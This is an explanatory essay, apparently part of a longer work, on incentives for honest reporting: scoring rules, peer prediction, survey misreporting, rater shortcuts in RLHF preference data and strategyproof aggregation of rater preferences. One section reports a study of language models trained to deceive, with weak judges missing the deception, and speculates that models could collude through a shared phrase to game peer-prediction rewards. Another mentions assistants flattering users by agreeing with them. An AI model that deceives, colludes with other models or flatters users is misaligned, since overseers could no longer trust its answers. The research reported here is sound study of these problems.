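The honest report is best only if the analyst has no other stake in the number. If someone else pays her 0.2 times whatever probability she reports, she does best to report 0.8 instead of 0.7. Scaling up the score reduces this shading but never eliminates it, because the expected score is flat at the truth, like the official's penalty in the first section. Multiplying the score by ten, for example, lowers her report to 0.71.

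Asking questions adaptively creates another reason to lie. Developers often choose each question based on earlier answers, a method called active learning, because it requires fewer labels. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) shows how a paid respondent can exploit this. The following bets use the numbers from one of the paper's examples.

Suppose a respondent believes that rain is 70 per cent likely. The researcher first offers her a choice between $1 if it rains and $1 if it stays dry. If she chooses rain, the researcher tests her confidence by offering $0.75 for rain or $1.50 for dry. If she chooses dry, the second offer is $1.50 for rain or $0.75 for dry. The researcher then pays out one of her two choices at random. She earns about $0.61 on average if she chooses honestly both times. If she falsely chooses dry first and then chooses rain, she earns about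 $0.68 on average, because the second offer pays more for rain.

Echenique and Prasad design a questioning method, based on a scoring rule, that limits what people can gain by misreporting to any small amount the researcher chooses. For estimating people's beliefs, it needs only slightly more questions than the fastest methods that ignore incentives.

### Paying raters who agree

For many labels the truth never arrives. If a developer simply paid two raters for agreeing, they could earn the full amount by always answering "yes". Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, solve this problem by subtracting the agreement one would expect anyway. In the simplest version, a rater's payment is

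Two raters gain one point if they give the same answer to a shared item and lose one point if their answers to two different items match.

Suppose half the true answers are "yes" and each rater is right 90 per cent of the time. They agree on a shared item when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Their answers to unrelated items match half the time.

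| What both raters do | Agreement on a shared item | Agreement on unrelated items | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge carefully | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Always answer "yes" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Use an obvious but irrelevant cue | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

More generally, if a share h of the true answers is "yes" and both raters have accuracy p, careful work earns an average of 2(2p − 1)²h(1 − h). (The closed form in the paper omits the 2, which does not affect its argument.) The payment is small when one answer is rare. If 5 per cent of comments are abusive, raters with 90 per cent accuracy earn an average of 0.06 per comment. To cover 5 cents' worth of effort, the developer would have to multiply the payments by 82 cents, compared with 16 cents for balanced labels. The average payment would then be the same in both cases, but a rater's income would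 depend much more on luck when abusive comments are rare.

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by changing strategy while the others work honestly. No other equilibrium in their model pays raters more. But raters in that model either observe the true quality with some error or answer at random. They have no shared signal unrelated to quality, which is why the strategy in the last row of the table can pay more than honesty.

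Answer length could be such a cue. In the earlier example of biased raters, someone who judged by length agreed with a careful rater 58 per cent of the time, so each would earn 0.08 when paired with the other. If everyone else reads the answers, a rater earns 0.32 by reading and 0.08 by judging by length. If everyone else judges by length, those payments become 0.08 and 0.50. Judging by length becomes the more profitable choice once about 36 per cent of the other raters do it, or sooner if reading takes effort. Honest reporting can therefore remain worthwhile when a few raters are lazy, but a common shortcut can spread to everyone.

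Trusted raters help less against a shared cue, such as length, than the theory suggests. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if each item has even a tiny chance of including a trusted rater, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium. Their proof works because blind agreement earns nothing, so a slight advantage for honesty is enough. Judging by length, however, earns 0.50. If everyone else judged by length, the developer would have to compare a rater with a perfectly accurate trusted rater on about 58 per cent of items before reading paid more than judging by length.

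Paying only for correct answers to checked items avoids this problem. In the same example, a careful rater gets 90 per cent of these items right, and a rater who judges by length gets 60 per cent right. If the developer secretly checks 5 per cent of items, a bonus of $3.33 for each correct answer makes it worthwhile for a rater to put 5 cents' worth of effort into every item. Dasgupta and Ghosh dismiss random checks as too wasteful at scale, but these bonuses would cost about 15 cents per item, plus the cost of the checks. That may be a reasonable price for labels that don't depend on a shared shortcut.

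*Optimum Statistical Estimation with Strategic Data Sources* (Cai, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, 2018) extends payment by comparison to numerical labels. The developer fits a regression to the other workers' data and pays each worker more the closer her value is to the prediction. Effort makes her value more precise, so the same level of effort is best for her whatever the others do. But the developer must know how effort affects each worker's accuracy, and the method assumes errors average zero. If all the other workers added 10 to their values, a worker would earn more by adding 10 too than by reporting honestly.

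### Peer prediction in practice

People can learn to profit by coordinating on uninformative reports, even when honest reporting is also an equilibrium in theory. In *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), participants did this in a repeated online game that used an earlier form of peer prediction. When payment did not depend on other players' reports, most told the truth. The game did not test Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction, which would have made constant answers worthless, and honesty took no more effort than lying.

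*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. Several models answer the same question. For two of them, A and B, a separate model called the expert estimates the probability of A's answer, first without seeing B's answer and then after seeing it. B's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. For example, if B's answer raises the probability from 10 to 40 per cent, B scores ln 4, or about 1.4. Like Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction, this removes credit for what the expert could have predicted without B's answer.

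The researchers first trained a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which reduced its accuracy. Training it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores then recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Asking a judge model with 7 billion parameters to grade the answers directly worked less well. In separate tests, judges did worse than guessing at recognising deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

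These results are promising for questions with definite answers, where honest models tend to agree because they are right. They are weaker evidence about deliberate misreporting for gain, since the models lied because the researchers had trained or instructed them to. The theorems also cover only a single model that deceives on its own, not several that collude. If all the models learned to include the same odd phrase, each answer might help a small expert that had never seen the phrase to predict the next answer, which would earn every model a reward. Models trained on similar data could develop such a shared habit without coordinating.

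### When reporters care about the model

Payments for accuracy may be too small to influence a reporter who wants the model to behave in a certain way. The developer can instead choose a learning rule under which exaggerating doesn't help the reporter.

Averaging reports gives raters a reason to exaggerate, as the formality example in the first section showed. Suppose five raters want an assistant's formality set at 3, 4, 5, 7 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. If they report honestly, the average is 5.4. But the two who want the least formality gain by reporting 0, and the two who want the most gain by reporting 10. Once the reports are 0, 0, 5, 10 and 10, no rater can gain by changing their report. The developer then sets formality at 5 instead of 5.4 and has false information about what four of the five raters want.

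With the median, the raters can all report honestly and the result is still 5. The rater who wants 8 gains nothing by reporting 10, because her report is already above the median. She can move the median only by reporting a value below 5, which would move it further from 8. The median is therefore strategyproof as long as each rater prefers results closer to her own ideal.

The same idea works for regression. Under least squares, a point has more influence on the fitted line the further it is from the line, so a reporter can gain by exaggerating. If the developer minimises the sum of absolute errors instead, a point's influence doesn't depend on its distance, and moving it further from the line on the same side doesn't change the fit. In *Incentive Compatible Regression Learning* (2010), Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia prove that, under mild conditions, minimising absolute error is strategyproof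 when each reporter cares about the prediction at a single point. Chen and Zheng place the paper among studies of people who care about the result of the learning, where the analyst often pays nothing.

That guarantee fails when a reporter supplies several values. Suppose one hospital has the values 1, 1 and 0, another has 0 and 0, and the developer fits a single number to all five. The median is 0, which leaves the first hospital with a total error of 2. If it reports 1, 1 and 1, the median becomes 1 and its true error falls to 1. To prevent this, Dekel and colleagues replace each of a reporter's values with the single number that best fits them all, then combine the data. The developer then treats the first hospital's data as 1, 1 and 1, so the hospital has no need to lie.

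This protection can make the model much less accurate. Suppose 51 of 100 equally large hospitals have the value 1 in 51 per cent of their records and 0 in the rest, and the other 49 hospitals have only zeros. The rule treats the first 51 as if all their records were 1, so it chooses 1. The average error is then about 0.74, compared with 0.26 for choosing 0. Dekel and colleagues prove that, when fitting a single number, the rule's total error is never more than three times the minimum, and that no deterministic strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee better. Even when everyone is honest, a plain median needs about 57 per cent more reports than the mean for the same precision if the data follow a bell curve.

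A more basic limitation is that reporters reveal what they want the model to predict under these rules, which may not be the true value. Whether the rule uses the mean or the median, a district that wants the highest possible growth forecast has no reason to report its actual growth. Strategyproof regression is therefore better suited to combining opinions about how a model should behave than to measuring growth. A later section covers the further problems that arise when raters compare answers instead of reporting numbers.

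### Matching the remedy to the motive

| Motive | Suitable remedy | What it requires | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the number itself | Random audits with penalties | An outside measurement of some reports | So many liars that a fixed audit budget is too small |
| Saving effort | Bonuses on checked items, or peer prediction | Some known answers, or raters whose errors are independent | A cheap cue that raters share, if payment depends on agreement |
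| Steering the model | A median or another strategyproof rule | Reporters whose wishes are what the developer wants to learn | A shared wish for a false result |

Scoring rules fit the second row when the truth becomes known later, and they reduce shading in the first row if the stakes are high enough.

Many reporters have more than one motive to misreport. Gujarat's auditors wanted to please their clients and to avoid the cost of measuring. Central payment and random assignment weakened the first motive, but an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still have invented the readings and kept the money. Back-checks made that risky. Taking the median of many ratings gives a rater no reason to exaggerate, but one report among a thousand almost never changes the median, so she also has little reason to read the answers carefully.

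## What do paid raters misreport, and what does it do to a model trained on their feedback?

Paid raters are tempted to save effort, and survey researchers have studied the same temptation for longer than AI developers have. They use the term "motivated misreporting" for giving incorrect answers to shorten an interview (Eckman, *Motivated Misreporting*).

### Survey answers that shorten the interview

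The opportunity to misreport usually comes from a filter question, whose answer decides which questions come next. Someone who says she bought no clothes this month skips the questions about what each item cost. Eckman estimates that households under-report their purchases by about 5 percentage points when they first take part in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, which feeds into the official inflation rate.

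Surveys generally get more "yes" answers if they ask all the filter questions before any follow-ups. This may be because people learn to say "no" to avoid follow-ups when these come right after each filter, or because people say "yes" too readily when the filters are grouped together. Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) compared telephone answers with official records and found strong support for the first explanation. They also found that under-reporting doesn't always occur. In the expenditure survey, people who took part four times didn't give worse answers as they became familiar with the questionnaire.

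Interviewers can take the same shortcut. *Interviewer Effects on a Network-Size Filter Question* (Josten and Trappmann, 2016) studied a German panel survey that asked people how many close friends and relatives they had outside their household. In the third year, the survey added five follow-up questions about each of the first three contacts, so an interviewer could skip up to 15 questions by recording a small number. Face-to-face interviewers earned a fixed amount per interview and worked mostly unsupervised, while telephone interviewers earned an hourly wage and supervisors often listened in.

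The share of people with fewer than three recorded contacts rose from 28.7 to 40.2 per cent in face-to-face interviews, but only from 13.6 to 14.1 per cent by telephone. People who are hard to reach by telephone may have fewer friends, which could explain the gap in the earlier year but not why it widened. Even among the 2,996 people who had the same face-to-face interviewer both times, the average number of contacts fell from 2.46 to 2.19, counting at most three per person.

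A minority of interviewers seems to account for much of this. The tenth of face-to-face interviewers who least often recorded three or more contacts did so in at most 21 per cent of their interviews, compared with at most 78 per cent for the corresponding tenth of telephone interviewers. Among the interviewers who did so most often, the two kinds hardly differed. But face-to-face interviewers already varied more than telephone interviewers before the follow-ups existed, so Josten and Trappmann think other departures from the script also played a part.

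The false answers barely changed the estimated effects of age, health or education on the number of contacts. This fits the bias formula in the third section, since an interviewer in a hurry has little reason to treat old and young respondents differently. But the false answers did distort the trend over time. Recorded contacts fell when the survey added the follow-ups and rose again the next year, when it dropped them.

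Pay and supervision varied together in this survey, so we can't tell from it which mattered more. Josten and Trappmann cite a supervised telephone survey by Kreuter, McCulloch and colleagues (2011), *The Effects of Asking Filter Questions in Interleafed Versus Grouped Format*, which paid some interviewers per interview and others by the hour. It found no difference in the answers to filter questions, so supervision may be enough to stop the shortcut. Olbrich likewise finds that audio recordings substantially reduce errors that face-to-face interviewers probably make on purpose.

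### How the task changes the labels

Labelling tasks also make some answers quicker than others. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly read from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one accepted more wrong figures than those who didn't. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, so the bonuses in the previous section may not work reliably, although Beck and colleagues cite other studies in which performance pay helped.

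A developer could hide the extra work until the rater has committed to an answer. *Misreporting to Looping Questions in Surveys* (Eckman and Kreuter, 2018) tested a similar idea by asking 1,102 people about past employers or homes. Half gave a total before seeing any follow-up questions, while the others answered the follow-ups about one employer or home before being asked whether there was another. One format produced more accurate counts and the other produced better answers to the follow-ups, so hiding the work has a drawback.

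A task's layout can matter even when raters have little to gain from a particular answer. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts for labelling the same 3,000 tweets as offensive language, hate speech, both or neither. They then trained BERT, a language model, on the labels from each layout and tested each resulting model on labels from all five.

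| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model's balanced accuracy, offensive | Model's balanced accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
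| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The single screen takes the fewest clicks and produced the fewest labels of either kind. In the last two layouts, people used each label more often when it came first, perhaps because they were tired by the second round. These raters earned a fixed hourly wage, so the study doesn't test payment per task, and some of the differences may reflect honest judgments. It also doesn't show which layout produces the right labels. The test labels came from five layouts, four of which used separate screens, so the model trained on single-screen labels may have scored lower on offensive language only because its raters used that label more narrowly.

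Performance targets can affect which items get labeled. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) describes an annotator who couldn't tell whether a product was a film or a video game. A colleague advised her to skip it, because low accuracy and a low hourly count both brought extra scrutiny. If many annotators skip such items, the data set will contain too few ambiguous cases, and a model tested on it will look better than it is.

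Carelessness also costs money when the developer catches it. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers hired 41 crowdworkers to judge how many people the word "they" referred to, and had to discard the work of 23. They had paid all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33.

### Raters who use a language model

Raters save more effort by passing the task to a language model than by guessing, and the result looks better. Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 30 to 40 per cent of crowdworkers used language models to produce text. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 34 per cent of participants on the Prolific platform admitted to using them for open-ended questions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and adds a survey of researchers, in which 44 of the 100 who had collected written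 answers from crowdworkers had noticed machine-written ones.

That 44 per cent is the share of researchers who had noticed machine-written answers, and it is only weak evidence of how many answers were machine-written. The figure could be too low, because researchers can't reliably recognise machine-written text. Among those with over five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60 per cent had noticed it. It could also be too high, because researchers who had met the problem may have been more willing to complete the survey. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed it, 25 excluded the suspect answers and six kept at least some without marking them.

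Comparisons of AI answers are probably harder to police than written text, because a rater can paste both answers into a chatbot and copy its choice, leaving no prose to inspect. If many raters use the same chatbot, they will agree with one another, and methods that infer accuracy from agreement will rate them highly. The reward model would then learn the chatbot's preferences from data labeled as human. Velutharambath and colleagues asked only about free text, so their survey doesn't measure how often this happens.

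### Gold questions, duplicates and reviewers

Gold questions are items with known answers that a developer hides among the ordinary ones. Suppose a rater has to get at least 16 of 20 right to keep working. A careful rater who is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 96 per cent chance of passing, and one who flips a coin has less than a 1 per cent chance.

A rater who always picks the longer answer can pass or fail depending on which gold questions the developer chose. This rater fails if the longer answer is better in 12 of the 20 questions, but passes if it is better in 18. Developers can accidentally let the rater pass by choosing questions on which earlier raters agreed, as *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) did for its four test questions. Agreement is likely to be highest where the better answer is also longer. Including several questions whose shorter answer is clearly better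 would catch the shortcut.

Gold questions also test only the skill they require. In *PolERo* (2026), a data set about how Romanian politicians avoid questions, annotators labeled each answer with a type of evasion and checked a machine-written summary of it. The researchers planted 60 wrong summaries, and the annotators flagged 58. This is good evidence that they read the texts, but much weaker evidence that they chose the right type of evasion, which is a harder judgment.

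On matters of taste, gold questions can cause misreporting. Suppose a rater prefers a blunt answer but thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the developer's key favours the polite one. If her job depends on matching the key, she should choose the polite answer. When the gold questions are well hidden, she should do this on every item of this kind, so the developer ends up collecting raters' guesses about the developer's taste. If she can recognise the gold questions, she can save her effort for them and rush the rest.

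Duplicate items test whether a rater makes the same choice twice. A rater who flips a coin does so half the time, and a careful rater with 90 per cent accuracy does so 82 per cent of the time if her mistakes are independent, but a rater who picks the longer answer every time always does. Reversing the order of the two answers in the duplicate exposes a rater who always picks the first, because she will contradict herself every time, but it doesn't expose a rater who always picks the longer one.

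Many projects have reviewers check the raters' labels. If approving a label takes one click but rejecting it means writing a correction, reviewers face the same temptation to approve errors as the participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Raters may also learn what a particular reviewer likes. A reviewer who labels a random sample without seeing the original labels can't simply approve them. The engineers in Gujarat checked the pollution auditors this way.

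### What the reward model learns

Raters who sometimes choose at random shrink the score differences a reward model learns, but raters who share a shortcut change which qualities it rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that scores one point higher than another wins 73 per cent of comparisons. If raters choose at random in 30 per cent of comparisons, it wins 0.7 × 73 + 0.3 × 50 = 66 per cent, and the fitted lead shrinks to 0.67 points. If they instead pick the longer answer in those comparisons, the fitted lead depends on length.

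| Comparison | Lead with careful raters | 30 per cent coin flips | 30 per cent pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is longer | 1 | 0.67 | 1.46 |
| Better answer is shorter | 1 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Equally good, different lengths | 0 | 0 | 0.62 for the longer |

When raters choose at random on some comparisons, the better answer still comes out ahead, and the developer can compensate by collecting roughly twice as many comparisons. When raters favor longer answers, more comparisons would only make the estimate of that preference more certain. A shorter answer that is truly better by half a point would end up behind by 0.26 points.

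Training the assistant can then enlarge a small bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives an example in which a fifth of all judgments shift 15 percentage points towards one style. Two equally good answers then split 53 to 47, which gives the favoured style a lead of 0.12 in log-odds. Developers usually penalise the assistant for moving away from the model it started as. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e^(lead/penalty strength), which is 3.3 for a penalty strength of 0.1.

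These results are calculated, and nobody has measured how much of a deployed assistant's behaviour comes from raters saving effort. The closest evidence concerns flattery. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that several commercial assistants tend to agree with users and that people's recorded choices favour answers that match the user's views. But raters may sincerely like such answers, in which case they are truthfully reporting a preference that the developer would rather not train on.

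### Treating wrong choices as rare exceptions

One way to make training less sensitive to bad comparisons is to let the model treat a few of them as exceptions. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, add a correction d to each comparison. If the rater chose A over B, the model gives that choice the probability

1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B) + d)),

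where s is the score. A positive d explains the choice without changing the scores. Training charges a penalty of λ for each unit of d, so d stays at zero unless the scores make the choice very surprising.

The cutoff is a probability of 1 − λ. If λ is 0.7, the method does not adjust any choice that has a probability of at least 30 per cent under the scores. For a choice with a probability of 5 per cent, it sets d at about 2.1, which raises the probability to 30 per cent. The comparison still pulls the scores towards the rater's choice, but with a strength of 0.70 instead of 0.95.

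Bukharin and colleagues prove that the learned scores approach the true ones if the number of corrupted comparisons grows more slowly than the data set. But with the penalty used in the proof, the best value of d is zero for every comparison, so the same guarantee applies to ordinary training and doesn't show that their method improves on it.

The experiments are better evidence. In simulated robot control, the method beat ordinary training in nearly every test, whether the wrong labels were random, came from giving too much weight to recent events, or reversed the clearest comparisons. The researchers also applied it to two sets of real human comparisons, using direct preference optimisation, which trains an assistant on the comparisons without a separate reward model. A Claude 3 model judged the outputs against those of the model before this training, and the win rate rose from 59.9 to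 64.1 per cent for dialogue and from 57.7 to 62.1 per cent for summaries. With 800 test prompts per task, chance could account for much of either gain. Deleting doubtful comparisons and training again did as well on summaries (62.6 per cent), though it took twice the computation.

The method applied a correction to 1.2 per cent of the dialogue comparisons and 10.8 per cent of the summary comparisons. These figures depend on λ, so they are not error rates. Claude 3's judgments differed from the human labels more often in the corrected comparisons, which suggests that many of those labels were mistakes, although the two models may also share preferences that the raters didn't have.

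The method misses a shared shortcut because the scores come to reflect it, and choices based on it then no longer look surprising. Suppose, as before, that three raters judge by length and a careful fourth is right 90 per cent of the time. When the shorter answer is better, only 22.5 per cent of their choices favour it. If the scores reflect that share and λ is 0.7, the careful rater's correct choices fall below the 30 per cent cutoff, so the method treats them as corrupted and gives them less weight.

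### The records that preference data lack

Better records of how raters work would reveal some shortcuts. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the preference data open to researchers typically contain the prompt, the answers, the rater's choice and often a timestamp. Rater identifiers are unreliable or missing. The data also usually lack reliable records of the time spent on each task, breaks, workload, what the rater had seen before and how the company assigned the work.

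They suggest that raters under stress, perhaps after hours of reading about violence or self-harm, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional support. They present this as a hypothesis to test and have not measured it. Most public evidence of such stress comes from content moderators, and little is known about people who compare AI answers.

The same records would help detect when raters are saving effort. With rater identifiers, a developer could check whether a rater's preference for long answers grows during a shift, or is stronger in the comparisons they finish fastest. Assignment records could show whether a preference appeared across a contractor's whole workforce on the day its pay rules changed. A change in the prompts could also cause such a shift, so the developer would have to compare similar prompts from before and after.

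Identifiers also matter for judging how much evidence a data set contains. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, each supplying one judgment, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments in the same group. The variance of the average is then 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9 times what it would be with independent raters, so the 1,000 judgments provide about as much evidence as 48 independent ones. The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, because nobody has measured it among people who rate AI answers. A developer who doesn't know which raters worked together can't measure it, and may greatly overestimate how precise the data are.

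## What can raters with a stake in the model's behaviour do to it?

Better records can expose a rater who rushes, but not one who reads every answer carefully and then makes whichever choice moves the assistant the way she wants. This rater may be a political campaigner, or just someone who dislikes long answers.

Suppose three raters' true scores for an answer are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the developer uses the mean, 0.5. If the third rater claims 3, the mean rises to 1.2. The median stays at 0.4, but it also doesn't reflect how much she really likes the answer. If all three raters would give a rival answer 0.45, the rival has the higher median, even though the raters value the first answer more in total.

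Raters usually compare answers instead of stating scores, but they can still exaggerate by choosing the answer they prefer more consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater who scores one answer 0.9 above another chooses it 71 per cent of the time. She has to choose it 95 per cent of the time to appear to score it 3 points higher. Duplicate items would not expose her, because a careful rater would also choose consistently.

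### How one rater can outweigh the others

Kleine Buening and colleagues examine a training method that estimates each rater's scores separately and picks the behaviour with the highest total. In one of their examples, two raters judge answers on two features, say brevity and warmth. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth. Answer A has 0.5 of each, while answer B has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth. If both raters report honestly, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins, which gives her 0.75 of brevity instead of 0.5.

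A rater can do far more damage by claiming to care about something that doesn't matter to anyone. Suppose answer A is worth 0.99 to each of nine raters and nothing to a tenth. Answer B is worth 0.1 to the tenth and nothing to the others, but it is full of emoji. The tenth rater claims to care about emoji nine times as strongly as each of the others cares about what A offers. The method then scores B at 8.96 and A at 8.91, so it selects B, and the total true value to the raters falls from 8.91 to 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single rater can cause an almost total loss of value this way.

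That proof covers the worst case for one published method, and it requires the method to accept one rater's claim to care as much as all the others combined. A developer could put every rater's weights on the same scale, and A would then win easily. But rescaling doesn't stop the smaller manipulation in the example of brevity and warmth, where the first rater's pretence still makes B win by 0.53 to 0.50.

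Many developers pool all the comparisons without estimating each rater's scores. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that an assistant that always gives the answer with the highest pooled score follows a voting rule called the Borda count. When every pair appears equally often, this rule picks the answer with the highest average win rate against the others. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, A, C. The minority can make B win by pretending to prefer C to A.

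| | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest choices | 60% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Minority pretends to prefer C to A | 60% | 60% | 100% | 60% | 70% |

The minority tells the truth whenever it compares A with B. It lies only about C, which nobody wants.

### The cost of making lies useless

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that any strategyproof method with k raters can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total, however much data it has. Their proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s that a voting rule with three or more possible outcomes is strategyproof only if it always follows the same voter.

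A rule that follows one rater can choose an answer that is much worse for the raters as a group. Suppose answer A is worth 1 to the first of ten raters and nothing to the others, while answer B is worth 0.99 to the first and 1 to each of the others. A rule that follows the first rater chooses A, for a total value of 1 instead of 9.99. Restricting the rule to two fixed answers avoids giving one rater control, but both answers may be bad.

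Picking the rater by lottery can lose just as much value. Suppose each of ten raters has a different favourite outcome, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all ten value a compromise at 0.99. The lottery still produces a total value of 1, while the compromise would produce 9.9. These are worst cases, and following any one rater loses little when raters largely agree.

### A median of the raters' weights

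Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by assuming that an answer's score is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer can set the average level of each feature independently. The best behaviour then maximises every feature with a positive weight and minimises every feature with a negative one. The only choice for each feature is between more and less, so a rater who wants more warmth gains nothing by exaggerating how much she wants it.

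Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's own comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights the rater reported.
3. For every combination of weights from these regions, take the median weight on each feature.
4. Score each possible behaviour by the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the behaviour with the highest score.

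This rule would be strategyproof if the developer knew the reported weights exactly. Because the developer has to estimate them, raters still have a small incentive to lie. Suppose a rater's true weight on humour is 0.1 and the margin of error is 0.3. The developer's estimate of her weight might come out negative and count as a vote for less humour. She can make that mistake unlikely by choosing as if her weight were 1.

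The most she can gain is roughly proportional to

κ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she makes, and κ is large if those comparisons reveal little about some feature. Four times as many comparisons would halve the limit. Guarantees about the quality of a trained model usually require data that cover only the best behaviour. This one requires each rater's data to cover every behaviour that a lie might produce, so a rater who never sees answers that differ in humour has more room to manipulate that feature.

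The algorithm's shortfall from the best possible average is at most roughly proportional to

√(d/k) + k × c × √(d/n),

where c is large if some rater's comparisons reveal little about the best behaviour. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. To double the number of raters without increasing the second term, the developer needs four times as many comparisons from each of them, or eight times as many in total.

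The first term shrinks only if the median of the raters' weights approaches the mean as the number of raters grows, which may not happen. If 60 per cent of raters have a weight of −0.1 on length and 40 per cent have a weight of 1, the median stays at −0.1 and the mean at 0.34 however many raters there are. The algorithm will make answers as short as possible, although longer ones would be worth more to raters in total. The guarantee is therefore convincing only when the weights are spread fairly evenly around their mean.

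Setting each feature independently is also unrealistic for written answers, since an assistant can't maximize detail and minimize length at the same time. The method requires reliable rater identifiers, which public preference data often lack, and anyone who can open several accounts gets several votes in the median.

### Limiting the gain from lying

Kim and colleagues want the assistant to give each answer about as often as raters rank it first, a goal called population-proportional alignment. They limit how far a whole group can raise the chance of its favourite answer by lying together, which strategyproofness does not cover, but they don't try to make honesty the best choice for every individual.

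Pooled comparisons set an upper limit on the share of raters who rank an answer first, though they don't reveal the share itself. If 40 per cent of raters put A first, A must win at least 40 per cent of its comparisons with every other answer. The share who rank an answer first therefore can't exceed that answer's lowest win rate. The method outputs each answer with a probability proportional to this limit.

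Suppose 40 per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C, 20 per cent rank them B, A, C, and 40 per cent rank them C, B, A. The lowest win rates are 40 per cent for A, 60 for B and 40 for C, so the assistant gives A 29 per cent of the time, B 43 per cent and C 29 per cent. If A's supporters pretend to rank C second, B's lowest win rate drops to 20 per cent. A's probability then rises to 40 per cent, but so does that of C, the answer they like least. The lie benefits them only if the value they place on B is closer to C's than to A's.

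Kim and colleagues prove that a group with a share w of the raters cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2. For a group with 40 per cent of the raters, this limit is 70 per cent, which is weak, but the limit for a particular set of comparisons is often lower. In this example it is 40 per cent, and A's supporters reached it.

They also simulated manipulation with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under standard training on pooled comparisons, lying made a group's favourite film more likely to be recommended, by an average of 6.1 percentage points. Under a version of their method that leans somewhat towards widely liked films, the gain was 0.09 points. But proportionality made the recommendations less popular. People preferred the recommended film to a random one 60 per cent of the time under the purely proportional version, compared with 78 per cent under standard training.

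### Following a random rater

Under random dictatorship, the assistant answers each question as one randomly chosen rater would want. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this rule is strategyproof in their model. A rater's report matters only when she is picked, and she then gets what she asked for, so she cannot gain by misreporting. The developer has to fix each rater's chance of being picked before seeing any reports.

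Following a randomly chosen rater works badly when a few raters care much more than the rest. Suppose nine raters would each gain 1 from answer A, and a tenth would gain 100 from answer B. Always choosing B gives a total gain of 100, while following a random rater gives an average total of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 100 = 18.1. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the proportion of the best possible total lost this way can get arbitrarily close to 100%.

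The researchers found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and AI answers (the last from 2,387 people). These data contained no small groups with very strong opposing preferences. But the researchers inferred how strongly people cared from how consistently they chose, and someone may choose consistently between answers that make little difference to them. The true losses could therefore be larger or smaller.

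Kim and colleagues point out that a developer who has only pooled comparisons can't apply the rule to three or more answers. If half the raters rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B. The pooled data are identical in the two cases, even though B is nobody's favourite in the first and half the raters' favourite in the second.

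Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that ordinary training on pooled comparisons can be strategyproof. In their model, the assistant chooses between two answers and gives each about as often as raters choose it, so voting for the worse answer only makes that answer more common. This is consistent with the example in which a minority pretended to prefer C. That lie worked because the assistant had three answers to choose from and always gave the one with the highest score.

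The result also assumes that the comparisons in training resemble those the assistant will face, and that honest raters always choose the answer they prefer. A rater who would honestly choose an answer 71 per cent of the time can still make it more common by choosing it every time.

### Public leaderboards

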